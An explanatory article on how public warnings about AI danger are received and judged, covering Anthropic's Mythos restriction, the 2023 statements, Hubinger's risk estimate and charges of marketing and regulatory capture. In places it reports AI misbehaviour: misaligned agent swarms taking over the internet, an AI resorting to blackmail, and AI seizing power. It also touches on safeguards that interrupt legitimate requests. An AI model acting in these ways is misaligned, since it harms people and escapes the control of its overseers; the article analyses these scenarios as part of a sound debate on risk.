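# Danger warnings from AI companies and researchers: how they are received, and how to judge whether they were overstated or understated

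## What a danger warning is and how it can turn out

A danger warning is a public statement that an AI system, or AI in general, could cause serious harm. Many of the best-known warnings come from the companies and researchers who build the technology. These warnings are hard to judge because the speaker usually knows more about the system than anyone else and also has something to gain or lose from how people react. Listeners have to decide how much to believe and what to do well before they can see the outcome.

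An announcement by the AI company Anthropic on 7 April 2026 shows the difficulty. The company said it did not plan to make its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic warned that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread to people who would not use them safely. It therefore gave the model to eleven partner organisations and some 40 others so they could find and repair the flaws in their own systems first.

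Some people treated the warning as an emergency. That same day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of several of the largest American banks at short notice to make sure the banks were protecting themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote that restricting access to the model sounded necessary in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

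Others took the warning as advertising. Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's rival OpenAI, accused the company of fear-based marketing on a podcast, as reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. In *The AI Mythos*, the media critic Naureckas (2026) quoted Brian Phillips, a writer at The Ringer, who saw "too dangerous to release" as a tactic the industry had used before. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute traced the pattern to a narrative that already had a name in the 1970s, and argued that it helps to hold off regulators.

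Doubters and believers both had real precedents, so precedent could not settle whether this warning was sound. Doubters could cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI held back in February 2019 and published in full nine months later. Cyberattacks had already damaged hospitals, companies and energy networks, which believers could cite in support of the warning. Anthropic estimated that cybercrime as a whole cost perhaps $500 billion a year.

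### Who gives warnings, and in what form

Executives often warn of danger in essays and interviews. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), acknowledges that his company's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. Companies also warn through restricted releases, such as the one for Mythos, in which they give a model only to chosen users or publish it in stages because they fear misuse.

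AI companies also give warnings in system cards, which describe a model's training, failures and safety problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) likens system cards to the side effects read out in a drug commercial, except that the AI companies volunteer them. It gives the example of an alarming story in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions of the humans involved, and public figures then repeated the story. Quanta suggests that a company might want its product to sound scarier than it is because this is "the best advertising money can't buy".

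Staff who resign have less to gain commercially from warning about AI. Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He evidently expected suspicion, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, reported that current employees agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety executive, who put the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent over the next decade, according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026).

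Academics and campaigners tend to use open letters, which executives sometimes sign too. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, collected signatures for a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

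Academics disagree about danger warnings, and a single expert may reject one warning while giving another. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) describes a press briefing by three Spanish researchers. Ramón López de Mántaras saw marketing and distraction in the talk of extinction. Senén Barro found no basis for saying that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk, but he also said that AI's abilities now give clear cause for concern about cybersecurity. Nuria Oliver went further and called existing tools dangerous, partly because they can behave in ways nobody foresaw.

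### Hype and criti-hype

Hype is a claim about a technology's power or effects that goes beyond the evidence. A danger warning can be hype as easily as a sales pitch can, since anyone who says a model could break into every major operating system is also saying the model is extremely capable.

Scholars define hype slightly differently. Placani, quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), defines it as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", so a claim has to be wrong or inflated to count. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines it more broadly, as any claim about performance or capability that lacks the support of sound, reproducible experiments or rigorous theory. Under this definition, a claim can be hype when someone makes it and still come true later. The broader definition is more useful for judging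 warnings because it separates two questions that people often confuse, whether the speaker had good grounds and whether the harm came.

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech (Vice, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*), coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's inflated claims and so spreads them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives an example from the US Senate. Senator Jeff Merkley objected to software that claims to read people's emotions because governments could use it to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. His objection assumes that the software works, which is what its makers want customers to think. A law written on that assumption may do little about the harm that the real, unreliable software causes.

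If a system can do what its maker says, a critic who accepts the maker's claim is correct. Anyone who calls a warning criti-hype therefore has to show that the evidence for the claimed capability is weak.

### Four outcomes, and one that breaks the table

Once the time for a warning has run out, there seem to be four possibilities.

| | Harm came | Harm did not come |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning given** | Correct warning | False alarm |
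| **No adequate warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

Weather services have kept this kind of account for decades, and their figures show that a good warner can often be wrong. *False alarms and close calls* (Barnes and colleagues, 2007) reports that the false alarm rate for American tornado warnings was 0.76 in 2003, meaning that only about one warning in four came true. The National Weather Service's goal for 2010 was to lower the rate to 0.70, which would still have left more than twice as many false alarms as hits. A service can reasonably accept such a ratio when a missed tornado does much more harm than an unnecessary hour spent sheltering.

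Tornado forecasters, though, can check afterwards whether a tornado came, because taking shelter does not stop it. With AI, acting on a warning can prevent the harm itself. An averted disaster is a harm that did not come because people acted on the warning. A false alarm, strictly, is a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. Both fall in the same cell of the table, so the table cannot separate them. Telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had acted, which nobody can observe.

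In the Mythos case, for example, one of the flaws Anthropic described had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD. The maintainers have since repaired it. If no one ever uses that flaw in an attack, the repair may be the reason, or perhaps no attacker would have found it anyway. Sceptics and supporters of the warning could therefore both take a year without attacks as evidence that they were right.

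### Wrong in size, in timing or in kind

The table also classifies every warning as either right or wrong, though few are entirely one or the other. Barnes and colleagues objected to the same practice in weather forecasting, arguing that a tornado warning that misses by two minutes should not count the same as one that misses by two hours. They proposed grades between a perfect warning and a false one, based on how far off the forecaster was on intensity, place and time.

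For AI, place usually matters less than the kind of harm. A danger warning can therefore be wrong in three respects:

- Size: the harm is larger or smaller than the speaker said.
- Timing: the harm comes earlier or later.
- Kind: the harm comes by another route, or falls on other people, than the speaker described.

Amodei's September 2026 essay contains a warning specific enough to classify this way. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned AI agents (agents pursuing aims their makers did not intend) could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. The 12 months end in September 2027, so the warning can't yet be placed in any of the four cells.

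Suppose such a takeover does happen, but in 2029, and it costs two trillion dollars. Amodei would have been right about the kind of harm, but his date would have been about two years too early and his damage estimate several times too low. Or suppose that by the summer of 2027 a swarm has hijacked only a few thousand machines and used them to steal hospital records. His timing would have been good, but he would have badly overstated the size and not described the theft of medical data. In both cases, a one-word verdict such as "overstated" would leave out most of what a listener could learn, because it doesn't say in what respect the warning was wrong.

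Amodei wrote about what a swarm could be *capable* of. If an AI system reached that ability on schedule but never used it, the warning would have been right about the danger even though no harm came.

### Why a sound 10 percent warning usually ends with nothing

Many warnings are about events that the speaker thinks are unlikely but would be terrible. The standard for judging these warnings is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about ten of them occur. The warnings about the other ninety were also good, even though those events didn't happen.

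The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock described a habit of judging a probability only by which side of 50 percent it fell on. *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More* (Brogan, 2022) illustrates this error with a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain. When the day stays dry, everyone says the forecaster was wrong. Listeners make the reverse mistake with a 10 percent warning. When nothing happens, they remember a false alarm, although the speaker had said that probably nothing would happen.

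If a harm that someone warned about doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence against the warning. Suppose an alarmed expert puts the chance of some harm at 10 percent, a calm one puts it at 1 percent, and a listener starts out evenly split on which of them to trust. If nothing happens, the listener's confidence in the alarmed expert should fall only from 50 percent to about 48, because the two experts gave that outcome similar chances, 90 and 99 percent. If the harm does happen, that confidence should rise to about 91 percent, because the alarmed expert thought it ten times as likely. Even if experts warn of ten separate harms that each have a 10 percent chance of happening, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that none of them will (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.35).

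A critic may fairly object that a low number protects the speaker, because no single event can prove an estimate of "10 percent" wrong. This is a reason to judge such speakers over many forecasts, or by the smaller predictions they make along the way. A single quiet outcome would count much more against a speaker who said "90 percent", cutting the listener's confidence in the same comparison from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

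Hubinger's estimate is especially hard to judge. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1 percent a year, so we will learn almost nothing about whether he was right if 2027 passes without a catastrophe. If the worst did happen, nobody would be left to evaluate the forecast.

This doesn't mean that a listener should wait, because precautions can be worth their cost even when the harm is unlikely. If there is a 10 percent chance of losing $1 billion, it makes sense on average to spend up to $100 million on a measure that would reliably prevent the loss, even though the money will look wasted nine times in ten.

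### The main warnings from 2019 to 2026

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 over "malicious applications", in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).
- 22 March 2023: an open letter, Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asks all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023: scientists and company heads sign the Center for AI Safety statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
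- Autumn 2025: a second Future of Life Institute statement, which has since gathered 134,015 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.
- January 2026: Amodei warns in an essay that AI could seize power, serve repressive states or help individuals to make biological weapons, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*.
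- January 2026: Amodei also repeats his forecast that AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, as Longport reported.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities.
- 8 September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic and says that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade; Hubinger gives his figure of more than 10 percent, as The New Indian Express reported.
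- September 2026: Amodei calls for slower progress and warns that AI agents could be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

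## Restating a warning as a claim that can be checked

The people who gave these warnings committed themselves to very different things. Amodei gave a date and a rough cost for the botnet he warned about, while others gave neither. A listener needs to know what the speaker claimed before asking whether a warning was overstated, because the claim is often narrower or vaguer than people remember.

A checkable claim is a warning restated with an event, a date, conditions and a probability, so that people can later find it right or wrong. To write one, start from the speaker's original words, including any follow-up posts, and not from a headline. Then record:

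- Speaker: who gave the warning, and what job they held at the time.
- Event: what they said would or could happen.
- Severity: the number of deaths, the cost, or some other measure of size.
- System: a model in use today, the next one, or a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.
- Conditions: what must hold for the claim to apply, such as "if nothing is done".
- Date: the deadline, and when the clock starts.
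- Probability: a number if the speaker gave one, and otherwise their exact word ("could", "will", "likely").
- Test: what would show the claim wrong.

If the speaker left something out, that entry should stay blank, because a listener who fills it with a guess ends up judging a claim the speaker never made.

The conditions attached to a forecast can change its number a great deal. Suppose an expert thinks a harm has a 30 percent chance of happening if governments do nothing and a 5 percent chance if they act, and puts the chance that they will act at 60 percent. Her overall estimate is 15 percent (0.4 × 30 plus 0.6 × 5). She could honestly give either 30 or 15 percent in an interview. If governments do act, nobody can test the 30 percent figure, but the 15 percent figure still applies because it included the chance that they would.

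The restated claim should also specify the event and the date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Amodei's of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's number is higher, but his event is much broader, so the two men may not disagree. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists two estimates by Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its makers intend). He gives a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI being built. The ten years start when somebody builds such a system, so the second estimate has no calendar deadline. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, similarly separates risks that recur every year,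 such as an asteroid strike, from risks that come with a single event, such as an invention.

### Four kinds of statement

People often argue about a warning because they disagree about what kind of statement it was. The examples below all concern the same hypothetical danger.

| Kind | Example | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "By the end of 2028, attackers will use AI to black out a large city." | See whether it happened by the date. |
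| Possibility | "AI could help attackers black out a large city." | Find out whether AI has the ability. |
| Precaution | "Don't release this model until power companies have repaired their systems." | Weigh the cost of waiting against the risk as people understood it at the time. |
| Regulatory threshold | "Developers must test every model above a certain size." | Count the harmless models it catches and the dangerous ones it misses. |

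A year without blackouts would count against only the prediction, and only if that year were 2028. Sceptics tend to treat precautions and thresholds as failed predictions. Supporters make the opposite mistake when they treat a claim that something "could" happen as a successful prediction after something loosely similar happens.

Thresholds are the easiest to misread, because they contain an exact number. A legislator can support a threshold while expecting most of the models above it to be harmless. Legislators often use the amount of computing used to train a model, since developers can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, covers such thresholds in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, the European Union's AI Act, and a California bill that the governor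 vetoed.

### The extinction statement of 2023

The people who signed the Center for AI Safety statement agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reports that this was the entire statement and that its preamble was more than twice as long.

The event is extinction, which is about as severe as an event can be. The statement gives no conditions, date or probability, and it identifies the system only as "AI". Its main verb is "should", so it is a call for precaution that rests on an unstated belief that extinction is possible. People who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it.

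The drafters kept the statement short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. But leaving out the specifics also means the statement can't be scored. Decades without a catastrophe would not refute it, nor would a catastrophe show that any signatory had foreseen when or how it would happen. The statement is still useful evidence that the heads of leading AI companies were willing to publicly treat extinction as a real possibility.

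Headlines made the claim sound more definite. The center's own press release was headed "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget ran a similar headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. Both turned the signatories' comparison of priorities into a comparison of the sizes of the risks. A person can think nuclear war is far more likely than extinction from AI and still want governments to work on both.

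### The pause letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, published two months earlier, is mainly a policy demand. Its signatories wanted labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. Nine days later, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market.

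The most alarming part of the letter is four questions. The signatories asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and whether we should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". They also asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. A question can't turn out false, though many readers will have taken these four as predictions. To turn the question about jobs into a claim that can be checked, a reader would have to choose a country, a share of jobs, a year and a probability, because the letter gives none of them.

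The letter does contain some plain assertions. The signatories wrote that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", which is a claim about what is possible. Near the end, they asked for institutions to cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause". This is an unqualified prediction, but they set no date and did not define "dramatic".

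The signatories argued that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. They did not predict that the next model would be catastrophic, so the letter isn't refuted just because companies have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 without ending civilisation. The fair way to judge the precaution is to ask whether the benefits of a six-month delay outweighed the harms, given what people knew in March 2023.

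### Hubinger's "more than 10 percent"

Evan Hubinger's September 2026 post, a reply to a colleague's resignation, gives a listener more to record, including a probability and a time frame. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes it at length. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He thought the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

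The "we" sentence states a possibility. Hubinger used "I" when he gave the number, so it is his own estimate and not Anthropic's. The event is the death of all humans, the system is one that does not exist yet, and the deadline is September 2036. He gave no conditions, so it is unclear whether he assumed that companies would carry on as they are or allowed for the chance that governments stop them. Gulf Daily News pointed out that he also did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

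The probability is only a lower limit. Forecasts of 11 percent and 60 percent would both satisfy it but could get very different Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If humanity survives to 2036, a forecast of 11 percent scores 0.012 and a forecast of 60 percent scores 0.36. Even if he had given an exact number, one forecast is too few to judge his calibration.

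It's also unclear how precise Hubinger meant to be. Axios explained that inside a lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving the odds of a crash. A careful record would therefore note how the speaker arrived at the number, if they said.

The steps leading to the catastrophe are easier to check than the catastrophe itself. Hubinger wrote that self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected, and that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. People can look for evidence on both points long before 2036. If AI systems in 2031 still depended on human researchers for every major improvement, the route he described would look much less likely to fit his timetable.

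Other people soon changed nearly every entry in this record:

- Date: Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) summed up the posts by Hubinger and two colleagues as a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". One of the colleagues had said that, but it cuts Hubinger's ten years to about four. If the risk were spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years would be only about 4 percent over four.
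- Probability: Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) wrote of a "non-zero chance", which would be true of a one-in-a-billion risk. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull The Plug, made it a flat 10 percent.
- Speaker: Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former Anthropic researcher. He still worked there, as Fortune (2026) reported, which matters to anyone weighing his motives.
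- System: Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, supposed that Hubinger meant AI agents with hacking tools that run for days without supervision. Hubinger had named superintelligence, and he had threatened nobody.

### Looking for predictions that failed

Critics often accuse people who warn about AI of crying wolf. Jones recalled past warnings about lost jobs, imminent dangers and loss of control, and wrote that "None of that has come to pass". If the accusation is right, someone should be able to point to a specific warning whose date has passed.

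Around the start of 2025, a blogger who shares the fear of extinction from AI looked for a specific prediction that events had disproved. The blogger began with five published accusations of crying wolf, none of which cited a failed prediction. Neither the two 2023 statements nor a well-known magazine article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, contained a dated forecast of catastrophe. Hinton had predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his prediction could not be proved wrong until 2043. Finally, the blogger asked for examples on Twitter, and none of the replies contained one.

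The search did find thresholds that were too low. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed that the European Union regulate general-purpose AI in tiers. By the blogger's account, the tier for models that could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned began at 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training). Meta had already used more than that to train Llama 2, which it had released for anyone to download a few months earlier. The blogger called the figure a mistake that adds to the impression of crying wolf, but did not count it as a failed prediction. According to a critic's list from January 2024, the Center for AI Safety also suggested this number to a US agency, as part of a definition of "powerful AI systems".

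The blogger was right to distinguish thresholds from predictions, but a threshold still reflects some idea of where danger might begin. If hundreds of models cross it without causing harm, that is modest evidence that its drafters overestimated the risk.

The search was weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the call for failed predictions, and the blogger's followers mostly shared the blogger's views, so the people most eager to supply one were the least likely to see it. One reply accused StopAI, a protest group, of claiming that every model above 10^23 FLOP risked causing extinction. The blogger could not verify this but thought it plausible, and asked readers not to judge a movement by its fringe. Whether "no credible source" holds therefore depends partly on who counts as credible.

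One prediction on the critic's list comes close to being a clear failure. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities, reportedly thought Llama 2 was more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. He gave amounts and compared the odds, but set no deadline. The search therefore shows that clear failures are hard to find, but some may still exist.

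Some critics would say that this is the problem, since people who never commit to a prediction can't be shown to be wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this argument against a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They write on the website of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument too. They ask for testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence, not for proof from a hostile superintelligence that already exists, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares had cited examples such as an AI model resorting to blackmail as evidence that AI develops alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail is a very human thing to do. Writing down beforehand what would count against the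 theory could have settled which side the example supported.

Journalists have made a similar complaint. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) objected that the resignation post Hubinger was replying to was vague and gave regulators no specific example to act on.

The blogger drew nearly the opposite lesson, advising fellow advocates to make fewer and less specific forecasts so that they would be less open to the charge of crying wolf. That may protect their reputations, but it gives listeners less to check. The blogger did accept a deadline, saying it will be fair to conclude that the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not emerged within ten years at most, by about the start of 2035. Like Amodei's botnet warning, the deadline concerns what AI can do, whether or not it ever does it.

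## Weighing the motives of the person or company giving the warning

After noting what a speaker claimed, a listener will usually want to know what the speaker stood to gain. Anthropic's warnings in 2026 came from a company that would soon be asking investors for money. Its initial public offering that November raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in one, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May.

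### The marketing argument

Critics who call danger warnings marketing are making an argument with four steps:

1. Anyone who says a product is dangerous implies that it is powerful.
2. Danger makes news, so the company gets attention it did not have to buy.
3. Customers and investors pay for power.
4. The company that defines the danger can offer itself as the remedy.

Coxon had insisted that his resignation was not a marketing stunt. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, replied that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising. He argued that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails,"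 he wrote. He thought the warnings worked as a sales pitch whether or not anyone intended them to, so his argument doesn't require anyone to be lying.

Brian Phillips, whom Naureckas quotes, thought AI companies also benefit from warning about danger because they are selling a story as much as a product. Ford's chief executive, by contrast, doesn't give speeches about how deadly a new pickup truck will be. People who believe the AI companies' story are less likely to judge the product on its merits. When Google's AI search suggested putting glue on pizza, they could treat the mistake as a side effect of a revolution.

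Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, describes a routine of "scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he points out that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019 before they moved to Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic warned about Mythos, its valuation rose sharply, and two months later it was selling a similar model to any paying customer.

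The fourth step also fits Anthropic. On its website, the company describes its work as "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier", so safety is part of what it sells. In the Mythos case, it offered the model that had found the flaws as a tool for repairing them.

With his idea of criti-hype, Lee Vinsel puts more of the blame on critics, who give a product free publicity when they repeat its maker's claims. In a later essay (2024), summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, he argued that researchers who denounce the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention and neglect the tools that are hurting people now. If he is right, an exaggerated warning can do damage even if it sells nothing, because it can draw researchers away from those tools.

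The third step is the weakest. A system's power to do harm is little evidence that it is useful, and companies don't seem to use danger as a selling point in the advertising they pay for. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. His examples show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters.

The share sale gives another test, because Anthropic was addressing the investors whom talk of danger is supposed to attract. In the video it made for them, Amodei led with the benefits, describing "an age of miracles" in which humanity could solve problems that had eluded it for millennia. He also said the company had to manage the technology's risks carefully.

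Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the legal document that describes a company to people who might buy its shares. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But companies have to list their risks in a prospectus, and shareholders can sue over an important omission, so much of that length may just be legal caution. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, read the document closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" and wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company.

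Anthropic's executives toned down their talk of extinction when they asked investors for money, which would be odd if they believed that such talk attracts investors. But the earlier warnings may still have helped as marketing if they had already made the company famous, leaving the executives free to be reassuring by then.

Marcus's point about the valuation shows only that it rose after the warning. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to its investor page. Growth that fast would raise a company's valuation even without a warning.

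People who accuse AI companies of exaggerating danger have motives too. Sam Altman, who accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, runs its main rival. He has also given the same kind of warning himself, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in a 2015 blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. He wrote the post some months before he helped found OpenAI, when he had no AI model to sell, so it is hard to dismiss as marketing.

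### The charge of regulatory capture

A company might also use fear to influence lawmakers. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, by then Anthropic's head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

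The charge makes economic sense because complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That would be a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a startup that brings in $10 million. If such a rule passes because people are afraid, the large company gains an advantage without persuading any customers.

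Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei published a rebuttal and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company.

The rules a company supports are better evidence of its motives than either side's statements. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Almost every startup falls below that threshold, and a company trying to crush small rivals would want those duties to apply to them. Anthropic could still benefit, for example if legislators require practices that it already follows and its large competitors don't.

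Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups have their own reasons to dislike regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the claim that safety talk is just one company's commercial tactic a "convenient line" for people who want AI to develop faster.

Defenders of the warnings often say that no company would invite regulation of its own product, but on its own this is a weak reply to Sacks, who accused Anthropic of wanting regulation. Later events support it better. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The company said possible consequences included investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government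 contracts and staff visas, and that it expected to keep speaking out anyway. If Anthropic hoped to win friendly rules by spreading fear, the strategy had worked badly with the federal government.

### What the warnings cost the people who give them

The most common reply to the marketing argument is that a company loses revenue when it withholds a product. Anthropic gave up some sales of Mythos, but the loss may have been small compared with the possible gain. If a general release would have raised its revenue by a tenth, for example, a two-month delay would have cost about $1.1 billion at the third quarter's rate. The company's valuation rose by some $535 billion between May and November, so a warning that produced even 1 percent of that rise would have added several times the lost revenue to the company's value. Waiting also costs little if the model isn't ready to sell or is too expensive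 to run for millions of users.

Marcus treats the later release as proof that the danger was never serious, but a company could make such a release whether or not its warning was sincere. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Marcus wrote that the company had "tacked some guardrails on". A sincere company might warn of the danger, restrict the model, give others time to repair their software, and then sell a version with safeguards. It would help to know how much of the danger the repairs and safeguards removed.

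Anthropic later said that the safeguards on the new models it released in September would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 percent less often, and that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI, which was warning customers that its own safeguards might stop legitimate work. Anthropic may have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or it may have accepted more risk to please customers before the share sale. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests got through before and after the change.

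Staff who resign give up pay, which makes their warnings harder to explain as salesmanship. Coxon left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). People who leave a company usually keep the shares they have already earned and lose the rest, so how much Coxon lost depends on how much he had earned by September. He may even have kept shares that gained from the company's success.

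The State of AI described safety resignations as a genre with its own conventions and noted that this one happened close to the share sale. An earlier one came that February, when Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned with a letter saying that "the world is in peril".

Coxon accused both his former employers of "gambling with our lives", so he was unlikely to be promoting them. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but weaker evidence that he was right. If a company has thousands of employees, a few of the most worried may resign publicly even when the typical employee isn't worried. The public hears from those who leave, but seldom from colleagues who looked at the same evidence and stayed calm.

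Academics who don't sell AI models, such as Yoshua Bengio, also warn of extinction, which is hard to explain as marketing. They have other incentives, including attention and research funding, but confidently debunking the warnings would bring those too. A harder problem is that academics often depend on companies for their evidence. A professor who is alarmed by Anthropic's test results is partly passing on Anthropic's warning. Her opinion is separate evidence only to the extent that she has tested the model herself or has an argument that doesn't rely on the company's results.

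### Which way companies usually err

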